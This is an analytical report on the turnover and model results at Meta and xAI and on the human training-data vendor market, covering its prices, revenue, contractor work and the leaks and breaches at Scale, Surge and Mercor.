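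People who knew the lab disagreed about how good this result was. Russ Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor and former vice president of AI research at Meta, praised how much TBD Lab had done in a short time. A former Meta AI employee told the Financial Times that the lab and Zuckerberg had set a low bar for the model while other labs were moving very fast. Williams suspected that the model was less useful than its test scores suggested, because Meta still lacked the post-training skill of Anthropic and OpenAI and relied too much on metrics. Meta answered Wang's critics by pointing to his record.

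Zuckerberg was more cautious at a staff meeting on 2 July. He said the development of AI agents had not sped up over the previous four months in the way Meta had expected, and that its bets on the new structure "haven't come to fruition yet". He conceded that the reorganisation had been less "clean" than it could have been, but said he expected more significant benefits within three to six months. Reuters heard a recording of the meeting, and Meta declined to comment.

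Wang wrote on X that Zuckerberg had meant the whole industry's progress, not Meta's, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned*. Wang's explanation is plausible for the remark about agents, since Zuckerberg said Meta's executives had been "super optimistic" about tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code when they planned the changes, but it can't explain the remark about Meta's own structure.

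At the same meeting Wang said the next model, Watermelon, had already matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on benchmarks that he didn't name. Watermelon was still in training and used about ten times as much computing as Avocado. A week later Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, an improved version of Muse Spark, along with models for images and video. Muse Spark 1.1 still trailed the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding benchmark, Weiss reports. In August Meta released a smaller open model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to open a later version of Muse Spark too, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

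Meta released Watermelon as Muse Wonder on 12 October, along with a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. "These are true frontier models," Wang told Bloomberg, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*. The launch came just over three months after Zuckerberg had asked staff for three to six months.

Some of Meta's most expensive recruits left within a year. Ruoming Pang left after seven months, according to Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI*. Andrew Tulloch left in September 2026, about 11 months after joining from Thinking Machines Lab. Meta was still recruiting, though, and Luke Metz had joined in August, Fried reported.

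### xAI loses its founders

Musk started xAI in March 2023 with 11 co-founders. By 28 March 2026 all 11 had reportedly left, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

The loss of all 11 founders is far beyond ordinary turnover. If each founder had a 20 percent chance of leaving in any year, the rate implied for Meta's hires, about 49 percent of founders would leave within three years. The chance that all 11 would leave independently is 0.49 to the power of 11, or roughly 1 in 2,600. Either the founders had a much higher chance of leaving than most lab staff, or they left for shared reasons, or both. Shared reasons could include the quality of the company's management, or money, because a sale of the company can make a founder's stake easier to sell.

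SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Two co-founders left in the second week of that month. Musk then reorganised the company into four areas: the Grok chatbot and its voice version, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a planned software company that AI agents would run. At a staff meeting, Musk said that "velocity and acceleration" were what mattered, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

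The new structure was in trouble within weeks. Managers from SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, reportedly came in to review xAI's staff and their work, and Macrohard stalled. On 12 March Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He compared this to an earlier process at Tesla (Fortune, 2026).

Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who oversaw image generation, announced his departure the same day. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported that Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with Zhang, also left. Manuel Kroiss, who led pre-training, told people that month that he was leaving. Ross Nordeen, whom Business Insider had described as Musk's "right-hand operator", was the last to leave.

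SpaceX's purchase of Cursor that summer brought in a large group of engineers who already worked together, but the upheaval continued. In November 2026 xAI cut jobs in the Grok Imagine team. By then, one of the four areas Musk had announced in February had stalled, and another had lost its leader and then more of its staff.

Meta's older AI units shrank and LeCun left, but the company kept thousands of people who knew its data centres, products and internal software. xAI, a young company, lost the people who had made most of its early technical decisions, including the head of the training stage that uses the most computing.

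### What each lab released

Meta's published scores deserve some suspicion after Llama 4, so independent tests are more useful. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one index. The scores below for Meta's models come from The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* and Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*.

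| Model | Lab | Released | Artificial Analysis index | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 18 | Far behind the leaders |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 73 (older version) | First |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 52 | Behind models from three rivals |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | October 2026 | 56 | Second to Claude Opus 5.5, with 58 |

The position is more informative than the score, because Artificial Analysis replaces old tests with harder ones. That is why Grok 4 has the highest score in the table despite being one of the oldest models. The index probably became harder during 2026 as well, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored above 52 in April, while its much newer successor, Gemini 4 Argon, scored only 53 in October.

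Muse Spark was weaker at long office tasks than its overall position suggests. On GDPval-AA, which rates models on such work, it had 1,427 points against 1,676 for GPT-5.4. If these ratings follow the usual chess formula, judges would prefer its answer with a probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(249/400)) ≈ 0.19

or in about one comparison out of five. By October this had changed. Muse Wonder Full scored 13.1 on a test of legal work, where GPT-6 Astra scored 8.6, and was narrowly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on financial analysis. It trailed both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on a health test.

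Meta did not hold second place on the index for long. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place 16 days after Muse Wonder came out. Still, Muse Wonder scored far higher than Llama 4 on tests that Meta didn't run.

xAI moved the other way. Grok 4 led the index in July 2025, when most of the founders were still at the company. By March 2026 Musk acknowledged that Grok lagged behind its main competitors, and it was especially weak at coding, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up*. Musk's reported remarks to Cursor's staff suggest that the rebuilding had not closed the gap by the summer. He had a motive to flatter people he was buying, but not to invent a weakness in a company he was about to take to the stock market.

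### Which explanation fits?

Meta's trouble began before the exits of 2025. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, Bosworth said a healthy lab has some people building the current model, others improving it step by step, and others exploring entirely new methods. He said Meta put everything it had into Llama 3, including the ideas it should have been developing for later, and "unwittingly killed the pipeline". When work on Llama 4 began, Meta was behind on reasoning and on mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a model for each word.

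Bosworth was an executive at the time, so he shares some responsibility for the failure he is explaining. But his account fits the dates. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and Meta released its first 19 months later.

The departures from Superintelligence Labs came after Llama 4, so they can't have caused its weakness. Earlier departures may have contributed, however, by leaving Meta with fewer people to explore new methods. Most of the researchers who wrote Meta's first Llama paper had left by the summer of 2025.

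A late start doesn't explain much about how well a lab performs. Meta had run an AI research lab for more than a decade when Llama 4 disappointed its users. xAI began in 2023, years after its rivals, and led the index about 28 months later. That rapid rise fits Dierickx and Cool's point that a leader's advantage is hard to keep if old know-how quickly loses its value.

Decisions by Zuckerberg and Musk affected both labs, but it is easier to see how Musk's would slow a model down. Zuckerberg repeatedly reorganised Meta's AI staff, and many of them were miserable, but the worst disruption fell outside TBD Lab, which had only about 100 researchers, its own space, plenty of computing power and Zuckerberg's attention. Musk's changes reached the people who trained xAI's models. He presented four areas as equally important in February and said in March that the whole company had been badly built.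 xAI lost its head of pre-training the same month.

Turnover probably did more harm at xAI than at Meta, but it is hard to say how much. Grok was already behind when Kroiss and Zhang left, so their exits can't have caused that weakness, though the earlier exits could have. Founders may also have left because they could see the company falling behind, as some engineers said of the departures from DeepMind.

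Meta's results offer a rough check on predictions from research on other organisations. Brooks's law implies that new staff would delay work already under way, and Meta never released Behemoth or Llama 4.5, though it may have judged them not worth finishing. Avocado, which Meta planned around the new team, was late by a few weeks at most.

Dierickx and Cool's theory implies that money can't buy know-how quickly, and Meta took nine months to reach the leading group and another six to approach the top. That is slow compared with how quickly it spent, but fast enough to suggest that much of the know-how arrived with the recruits. It is too early to tell whether those recruits will leave at the rate found among Wall Street's star analysts, about a third of whom left their new banks within three years. Meta's recruits joined in mid-2025, so they will not reach three years until 2028.

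Greater computing power is a plausible alternative to all these explanations. Meta trained Muse Wonder in a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt, using about ten times as much computing power as it had for Muse Spark. Any competent team with that much computing power would probably have achieved some of the improvement between April and October.

Muse Spark is better evidence that the new staff helped. By Meta's own figures, it matched Llama 4 Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the computing power, a gain that extra chips can't explain. But rivals had published a good deal about efficient training in the meantime, so the old Llama team might have achieved part of the gain without them.

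Meta changed its leaders, researchers, methods, data suppliers and computing budget within about a year, and nobody can observe what the old team would have done with the same money. xAI changed almost as much and also got a new owner. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of so many changes. Both companies also rebuilt because they were doing badly, and companies in that position often improve somewhat whatever they do. By comparison, Google recovered within months of its best-known departures without buying a data vendor or replacing most of its lab.

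## What do data vendors sell, and how far do labs depend on them?

Meta's purchase of half of Scale AI was an unusual way to secure training data. Labs normally order from several vendors at once and often agree prices for only a few months at a time. Prices have risen with the qualifications of the people who do the work.

### From labelled pictures to expert work

In the early 2010s vendors mostly sold labels. According to *Feeding the machine*, thousands of people earned pennies labelling images of cats and dogs on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small online jobs. Scale AI later refined the method with its own platform, Remotasks, where workers drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones for makers of self-driving cars. Almost anyone could do this work, so a vendor could grow just by adding people.

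Labs needed better-qualified workers for chatbots, because judging medical advice, for example, takes medical training. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor describes a shift in about 2024 from low-skilled crowds to teams of engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers who write tests and RL environments. Mercor sells these experts' work, so it has an interest in describing the shift this way, but its competitors have moved in the same direction. The new work can be very detailed, as in OpenAI's medical benchmark, which has nearly 50,000 criteria. Answers to one question, about an unresponsive neighbour, earn points for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria.

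Vendors also sell evaluations, which are tests that labs use to find weaknesses in their models. Scale hopes that a lab will find a weakness with its tests and then buy the data to fix it from Scale too, so Scale has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses.

The newest large product is the RL environment. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) found more than 35 start-ups selling them, most with fewer than 20 employees and between one and three customers. Some hire programmers to copy the interface of a site such as DoorDash, so that a model can practise ordering food without placing real orders. A copy costs about $20,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds, which would come to a few million dollars, and can reuse them for later models. Barber and Denain were told that a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Investors valued Fleet,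 a two-year-old start-up that sells such copies, at $750 million in April 2026 (Palazzolo, *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*, 2026).

Labs also use vendors to get knowledge that companies won't share. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, explained at a conference that an investment bank has little reason to help automate its own business, so labs hire the bank's former employees through Mercor. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Mercor paid such people up to $200 an hour. Mercor tells them not to upload documents from a former workplace, though Foody conceded that some might anyway.

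OpenAI and Handshake reportedly asked contractors for real files from past and present jobs, including spreadsheets, presentations and code. Contractors had to remove confidential material themselves with a tool OpenAI recommended. Legal experts called this risky, and OpenAI declined to comment, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI reportedly requests contractors upload past professional work data*.

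### One order, from specification to invoice

Suppose again that a lab wants several thousand contract reviews. Its staff write the specification, and the vendor looks for lawyers. At Mercor, software reads each applicant's CV and then conducts a 20-minute video interview, according to *Mercor*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. A vendor can also use another recruiter, which puts two companies between the contractors and the lab. For Project Lily, in which contractors rate ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI, Mercor found people through the firm Crossing Hurdles and paid more than $50 an hour, according to Point.md's *OpenAI angajează contractori pentru a citi conversațiile reale ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT*.

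The lawyers then start work, sometimes on the lab's own software, such as Feather, OpenAI's private platform for contractors. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a rating job. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads a real ChatGPT user's message or whole conversation, and summarises what the user seems to want. The contractor then rates and criticises a set of answers from the model. For contract reviews, the lawyer would instead write an ideal answer or a rubric.

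Other contractors check the results. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes instructions telling these reviewers to look for colleagues who secretly use AI. The reviewers are not allowed to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation, or to rely on AI-detection software, which the instructions call unreliable. They must not tell a colleague what made them suspicious, because that would make the next attempt easier to hide.

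Once the lab has the data, the vendor bills the lab and pays the contractors. *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026), written by two Mercor engineers, describes the records behind each payment, from the contract and work log to the price, ledger and invoice. If any two records disagree, someone may not get paid. The engineers admit that project leads recorded some finished tasks by hand in a spreadsheet and issued the bonuses themselves, so a lead could forget a bonus or mistype the amount. Mercor is automating these steps.

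Nobody outside the lab sees the whole process. A Project Lily contractor doesn't see the username, but does see the user's words and sometimes a summary of earlier chats, which may mention where the user lives. OpenAI runs a filter to remove personal details and acknowledges that it misses some. The project documents that Cox saw did not specify which model the ratings would train. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review, and Point.md reports that it limits this to users who have agreed to help improve its models.

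The vendor knows who the contractors are and what the lab ordered, but often doesn't know how the lab uses the data. One founder told Barber and Denain it would be "pretty hard to answer" whether customers used the company's environments for reinforcement learning or to collect good examples for a model to imitate. Only the lab can measure whether the data improved its model, so a vendor may have to judge the quality of its work largely by whether the lab orders again.

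### Five vendors compared

The main vendors now sell overlapping products, but they differ a lot in size and pay. Mercor's revenue figure in the table comes from The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, and its average pay figure comes from Sacra. The other revenue and pay figures come from *Feeding the machine*.

| Vendor | Main products | Revenue | Reported pay |
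|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Expert answers, rubrics, benchmarks, RL environments | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | Over $85 an hour on average |
| Surge AI | Ratings and expert data, RL environments | Over $1 billion in 2024 | About $30 an hour |
| Scale AI | Labels, expert data, evaluations, software for businesses and governments | $870 million in 2024; $2 billion expected in 2025 | – |
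| Handshake | Data from graduates and academics, RL environments | $150 million a year, at the rate of November 2025 | – |
| Turing | Data made by people, copies of websites and apps | – | – |

These figures cover different periods, and some are less reliable than others. For example, Kourabi and Patel put Scale's 2024 revenue at more than $1.4 billion, over 50% higher than the figure in the table. One of the two may be an annualised rate, which multiplies a recent month's revenue by 12 and so exceeds a growing company's actual sales for the year. Scale also earns part of its revenue from customers other than AI labs. In late 2025 it said its data business and its applications business each brought in hundreds of millions of dollars.

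Pay differs mostly because the vendors recruit different kinds of workers. Surge's $30 is the usual rate on Data Annotation Tech, its platform for a wide range of raters, while Mercor recruits more doctors, lawyers and bankers. Handshake already had 20 million students and graduates on its job site, so it can find a physicist without spending much on advertising.

New vendors can grow quickly. Snorkel AI used to sell software, but in September 2025 it began to sell finished datasets and environments. Within a year its annualised revenue rose from about $20 million to more than $350 million, according to Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. Snorkel charges for the data instead of the hours people spend on it, and its chief executive, Alex Ratner, said this lets it pay experts more and still protect its margin.

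### What Mercor keeps

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. About 91 percent of the half-year revenue, or $559 million, came from companies that develop AI models. Mercor has told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its largest customers.

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. Two-thirds of $614 million is about $409 million, or $2.3 million a day, which agrees with Brazeal and Shimozawa's statement that Mercor pays out over $2 million daily. That leaves roughly $205 million for Mercor's own staff, computing, other costs and profit.

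If an expert gets $85 an hour and that is two-thirds of the price, the lab pays about $127 an hour. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying contractors and other direct costs, was about 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects 46 percent in 2027 and 56 percent in 2030. To reach 56 percent, it would have to keep direct costs to 44 cents of each dollar of revenue, which it could do by paying people less, charging more, or selling products that take less human work.

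Mercor has begun to move towards such products. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, which had copied hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on. Mercor also spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). The comparison presumably leaves out contractors, who cost far more than the models or the employees.

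In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier. Some of the money went to employees who sold shares, but Mercor hasn't published how much (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October. On that estimate, the valuation is less than 7 times annual revenue, but about 20 times what Mercor keeps in a year after paying contractors. The second multiple is better for comparison with a software company's, because software companies keep most of their revenue.

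### How much do labs spend?

No lab publishes what it pays for human data, and estimates vary widely. *Feeding the machine* cites investors and industry insiders who said labs were spending more than $10 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from about five companies. That would average around $2 billion each. But OpenAI expected to spend $500 million on training data in 2026, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. Kourabi and Patel believe OpenAI spends more on data than any other lab, and labs' spending was rising, so the two figures are unlikely to both be right if they cover the same things.

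Judging by vendors' sales, the $10 billion figure is probably too high, or else it includes labs' own data staff and licences for existing material. For 2025, Scale expected sales of about $2 billion, Mercor had about $361 million, and Handshake had less than $150 million. Kourabi and Patel put Surge's annualised revenue at close to $1 billion at the start of 2026. These add up to about $3.5 billion, and some of Scale's share came from governments and ordinary businesses. Turing and dozens of smaller vendors would have to sell nearly twice as much as these four companies combined to bring the total to $10 billion.

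OpenAI's $500 million forecast looks too low for 2026. Mercor alone sold more than that to model developers in six months, and OpenAI also buys from Surge and Handshake. The forecast may cover only some kinds of data, or OpenAI may have made it before demand rose quickly.

Known spending on RL environments is also smaller than the amount discussed. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over a year, but no source confirms that Anthropic spent that much. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, calls Anthropic the largest buyer but puts its spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, though rising fast.

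Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted prices of $200 to $2,000 for one task in an environment, and up to $20,000 for a rare, complicated piece of software engineering. At $1,000 each, a budget of $1 billion would buy a million tasks. Mechanize, a company that sells environments, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. If so, a bad task usually wastes more money in computing than it cost to buy. A lab that accepts this argument has reason to choose a vendor for quality over price, though Mechanize benefits if labs pay more for good tasks.

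Even the high estimates of data spending are small next to other research costs. If OpenAI spent $2 billion on data in 2026, that would be about a tenth of the $19 billion it is projected to spend on research computing that year, and $500 million would be less than 3 percent. A lab can therefore afford to pay a vendor's margin for a long time. Having expensive chips and too little good data to train on would hurt it much more.

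### Who depends on whom?

A vendor depends on a few labs for most of its income, so losing them can do it serious harm. Appen, an Australian company, was worth the equivalent of more than $4.3 billion in August 2020. Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon provided 80 percent of its revenue. By late 2025, after labs changed their methods and customers left, its value had fallen 97 percent to less than $130 million.

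Mercor's 91 percent covers all of its model-developer customers, not just the top five, so it is not directly comparable with Appen's 80 percent. Foody has compared Mercor's position to that of the chip designer Nvidia, which got 61 percent of its revenue from four customers. But Nvidia's customers have few other sources of equally good chips, while every large AI developer already buys data from more than one vendor.

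Labs can leave a vendor quickly. After Meta's deal with Scale in June 2025, several of Meta's rivals cut or stopped their orders from Scale. Demand at Handshake tripled overnight, and its AI business grew from 3 to 150 people in five months. Turing also gained. No account of that summer mentions a model that came out late because its developer had left Scale. By September, Scale's interim chief executive said it was again working with Google, OpenAI and xAI, so some labs had not left for good. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach in 2026.

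Labs have worked to make it easy to switch vendors. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic buys environments from more than a dozen companies and was the first customer of many of them. They think it requires most vendors to follow its technical standards, so that different companies' environments work in much the same way. In their view, Anthropic wants many interchangeable suppliers to push prices down, and accepts the extra work of managing them. OpenAI buys from fewer vendors, and Google's separate research teams place their own orders.

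Switching vendors still takes time, because a new vendor has to find experts, explain the lab's standards to them and discard their early mistakes. This could delay a half-finished project by weeks. Exclusive contracts are another reason not to switch, since a lab that stops buying from a vendor may lose that vendor's best environments to a competitor. Two founders told Barber and Denain that a lab pays four to five times as much for exclusive use. There are only about five very large buyers, so a vendor would have to sell the same environment to nearly all of them to earn as much without exclusivity.

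Labs therefore depend heavily on vendors as a group, but much less on any one of them. A vendor that loses a large customer has few others of that size to turn to. Mercor hopes to widen its customer base by selling tests and training to ordinary companies, and the bank Citi is already a customer. It predicts that start-ups and large companies will bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028, and that the developers' share will fall below a third by 2030. Mercor has a strong incentive to make such a forecast because it is raising money, and its growth so far has come mainly from labs.

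### The people who do the work

Vendors can survive losing an order partly because contractors bear much of the loss. If a lab that provides a quarter of Mercor's revenue left, Mercor would also stop paying for a quarter of the work, which is most of the cost of filling orders. Sacra reports that Mercor has just over 400 full-time employees and that a single project can use more than 5,000 contractors. When such a project ends, the vendor doesn't owe its contractors the notice or salary that employees would get.

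For many contractors this work is side income. Mercor pays about $14 million a week to roughly 30,000 active contractors, or about $470 each. At $85 an hour, that is about five and a half hours of work. Some contractors work full time, and Brazeal and Shimozawa mention some who rely on the weekly payment for their rent. But the low average suggests that many experts could leave without much hardship, so a vendor that pays late or wastes their time may lose the most qualified first.

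Mercor became a competitor to Scale partly because the software engineers it had recruited for Scale in 2024 complained about missing pay, and Foody decided to deal with the labs directly. Workers in California have since sued both Scale and Surge over wages. More than 60 data workers around the world told Business Insider that the job could pay thousands of dollars a month but was often monotonous and chaotic, and sometimes morally exhausting, according to Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026).

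Boredom affects quality as well as supply. OpenAI's projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the people Cox interviewed said vendors had dismissed colleagues for using AI to do the work. One contractor who admitted using AI felt "no joy in the work". Another, who had worked for several AI companies, sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose. Mercor replied that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches. Four contractors are too few to show how common this is, though one of Barber and Denain's interviewees, a researcher at a young lab, also named it as a problem.

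The vendors' own employees are in a much stronger position. In February 2026 Mercor messaged staff at micro1, a smaller competitor, and offered some of them signing bonuses of $500,000 to $2 million, according to Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026). Scale had earlier sued Mercor, claiming that Mercor had hired away an employee who took clients along. Scale later dropped the case for good, Sacra reports. Barber and Denain heard that finding experts is easier than managing them. If that is right, such offers make sense, because few people can keep a thousand lawyers working to one standard. The offers also mean that a lab can lose the person who understands its order even if it stays with the same vendor.

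### Can labs do without vendors?

Labs can hire their own annotators. xAI has advertised for "AI tutors" since it launched, and OpenAI is building an in-house team for human data, Kourabi and Patel report. At Mercor's rates, a lab could save up to a third of the price, less whatever it spent on recruiting, checking and paying people itself. It would also take on the risk, which contractors now bear, that its data needs will change. A lab that buys from a vendor can just order something else. xAI cut its annotation staff in 2025 and was hiring tutors again by January 2026.

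Meta used its own employees to produce data, moving engineers into data work and recording how employees used their computers. The recordings were a cheap way to collect realistic examples of office tasks, but some employees opposed the programme, and Meta paused it in June 2026. *Researchers Record Their Work So AI Can Do Their Jobs*, by Drew, describes how some AI researchers had recorded their own work to help train models that might replace them. Both sets of recordings cover jobs at technology companies, so they would teach a model little about nursing or contract law.

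A lab's own products can provide a wider range of data. Google owns widely used programs for documents, spreadsheets and email, so it doesn't have to buy copies of them for its models to practice on. Cursor's users generate the kind of coding data that labs pay for, which may be part of why SpaceX bought the company. Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers acquire failed start-ups for their private code. A lab can also buy all or part of a data vendor, though Meta still went to Scale's competitors after buying a stake in Scale.

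The cheapest alternative is to have models make the data. This works best in programming, where a computer can check the result. SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, began with about 450,000 proposed changes to open-source programs. Software kept a change only if at least one test failed before it and passed afterwards, with nothing else broken. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained, just under 5 percent. A related method, SWE-smith, puts errors into working code and has a model find them. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from public code to train one of its models. At the prices Barber and Denain heard, a vendor would have charged between about $5 million and $49 million for that many tasks.

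No such test exists for a contract review. A model can write the rubric, and some companies sell rubrics made this way, but the model may leave out the clause that the lab wants it to learn to notice. Kourabi and Patel expect model-written rubrics to improve, although in early 2026 labs still mainly used human-written ones. Ratner expects all useful training data to need both automation and some human input for the foreseeable future. At Snorkel, experts design the tasks and rubrics while AI does much of the checking. If that becomes normal, labs will buy fewer hours of human work per task, though they may still buy more hours in total.

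How long labs will need vendors depends mainly on how well models apply what they learn in one field to another. If training in accounting and mathematics were enough to prepare a tax return, a lab wouldn't need new examples for every tax form. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, points out that labs predict this kind of progress while spending more and more on data for particular jobs. Foody, who stands to gain if he is right, also argues that reinforcement learning carries over only to closely related tasks. Mercor's annualised revenue roughly quadrupled between the end of 2025 and October 2026, while models improved very quickly, which supports their view so far. But labs could also be buying more because each task is now worth more to them, and a lab that expects to need much less data in three years may still want as much as it can get today.

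## What happens when a data vendor is bought by a rival, hacked, or works for competitors?

A lab can usually move its orders to another vendor within weeks, but it can't take back what the first vendor has learned. Since 2025 a competitor has bought nearly half of one large vendor, hackers have broken into another, and reporters have found several selling to Chinese labs.

### What a vendor learns from an order

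In the contract-review example, the vendor can learn from the rubrics what the lab counts as a good answer, down to the weight of each clause. It can also infer roughly how often the lab's model succeeds now from the difficulty the lab asks for, because labs want tasks that the model passes only some of the time. The vendor may also be able to guess the date of the next training run from the deadline.

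A vendor can learn more from repeat orders. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes labs that run experiments, find what the model still can't do and come back for data to fill the gaps. If the second order drops renewal clauses and asks for harder questions about liability, the vendor can guess that the first batch worked and that the model still fails on liability. Several orders for tax returns suggest that the lab is developing a tax product.

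Some of this information goes out of date quickly, since a weakness in March may be gone by September. Scoring rules and methods of checking data probably stay useful for longer, and a competitor that had them could skip a lot of trial and error.

Many people see part of a lab's order. Contractors read the instructions, and the vendor's managers see most of the rest. According to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*, Mercor's help pages list Slack, Airtable and Notion among its project tools, so a lab's material may also be stored on other companies' servers. ARI's *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), a white paper from a US policy group, reports that many annotation companies have workers in several countries.

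### Scale after the Meta deal

Meta's deal with Scale in June 2025 put Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a lab that competed with two of Scale's other customers, Google and OpenAI. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year, a tenth of the $2 billion that Scale hoped to take in. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, citing Reuters, attributes the planned departure to rival labs' fear that their plans and technical methods would leak. Google declined to comment.

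According to NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI told CNBC that the Meta deal had not influenced its decision to stop working with Scale. OpenAI said it had been winding down that work for 6 to 12 months and wanted suppliers that had kept pace with innovation. Outsiders can't check this, but it fits what Meta's researchers reportedly thought of Scale's data. If OpenAI's account is right, Scale was losing one of its best-known customers before anyone had reason to doubt its neutrality.

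Jason Droege, who replaced Wang as interim chief executive, wrote to customers that Scale was "unequivocally, an independent company" and would keep working with any lab's models. Meta's lack of voting rights supports the claim of independence. But Scale AI (2026) identified Wang as chairman of its board in a July 2026 announcement, when he was also running Meta's AI division. There is no public evidence that he passed on a customer's secrets, but customers had no way to check, and Wang could remember what Google had been buying without access to Scale's files.

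In July 2025 Scale laid off 500 contractors and about 200 employees, or 14 percent of its staff. It also merged 16 teams in its generative AI unit into five. Jackson (2025), in *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*, reports that Scale blamed shifts in demand and said it had expanded the unit too quickly. Foody said Mercor was already getting a large number of orders from customers leaving Scale.

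Scale then put more effort into selling AI systems to companies and governments. It signed deals with the oil company BP, the Mayo Clinic and the law firm Simpson Thacher. In August 2026 it appointed a permanent chief executive, Francis deSouza, who had been chief operating officer of Google Cloud and run its security products. Four months later it cut the frontier data jobs mentioned earlier. Mint reported that a Scale spokesman told Business Insider the company was still investing in that business and was restructuring the team to suit its customers' changing needs.

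Scale's revenue doesn't seem to have collapsed. It was reportedly $870 million in 2024, and Forbes projected that it would pass $1 billion in 2026. That would be at least 15 percent more than in 2024, but only about half of what Scale had expected for 2025. If Kourabi and Patel's higher estimate for 2024 is right, revenue may have fallen. Some of the 2026 revenue comes from the newer corporate contracts, so sales to frontier labs have probably done worse than the total.

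Competitors grew much faster over the same period. The annualised revenue of micro1, a smaller vendor, was about $7 million in early 2025. In September 2026 alone it took in about $86 million, according to Business Today's *Meet Ali Ansari*. Scale might have lost market share to such companies anyway, since OpenAI was unhappy with it before the deal and Scale admitted it had expanded too fast. The timing of Google's decision is the best evidence that ownership mattered too.

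### Open documents and the Mercor breach

Scale gave its customers another reason to worry in the same month as the Meta deal. Jackson reports that it had left private emails and confidential training material for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that outsiders could open. Outsiders could also edit some of the files, so they could have changed a lab's instructions to its contractors.

Surge had a similar problem weeks later. The encyclopedia entry *Surge AI* cites a July 2025 report in Inc. that the company had left an internal safety document public. It also cites a Business Insider report on a leaked list showing which websites were used to improve Anthropic's chatbot and which were off limits.

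The Mercor breach of March 2026 was part of a deliberate attack that also had other targets. The attack spread through LiteLLM, free software that lets a program use many companies' AI models over one connection. A hacking group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and used it to steal a LiteLLM maintainer's login details. The group then published two infected versions of LiteLLM, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. Computers that ran them could send their passwords and access keys to the attackers, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

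Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks security incidents, recorded Mercor as the first victim of the campaign to come forward. Mercor's spokesperson said the company had acted promptly to contain the incident and brought in outside investigators. She did not comment on whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' or contractors' data, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*.

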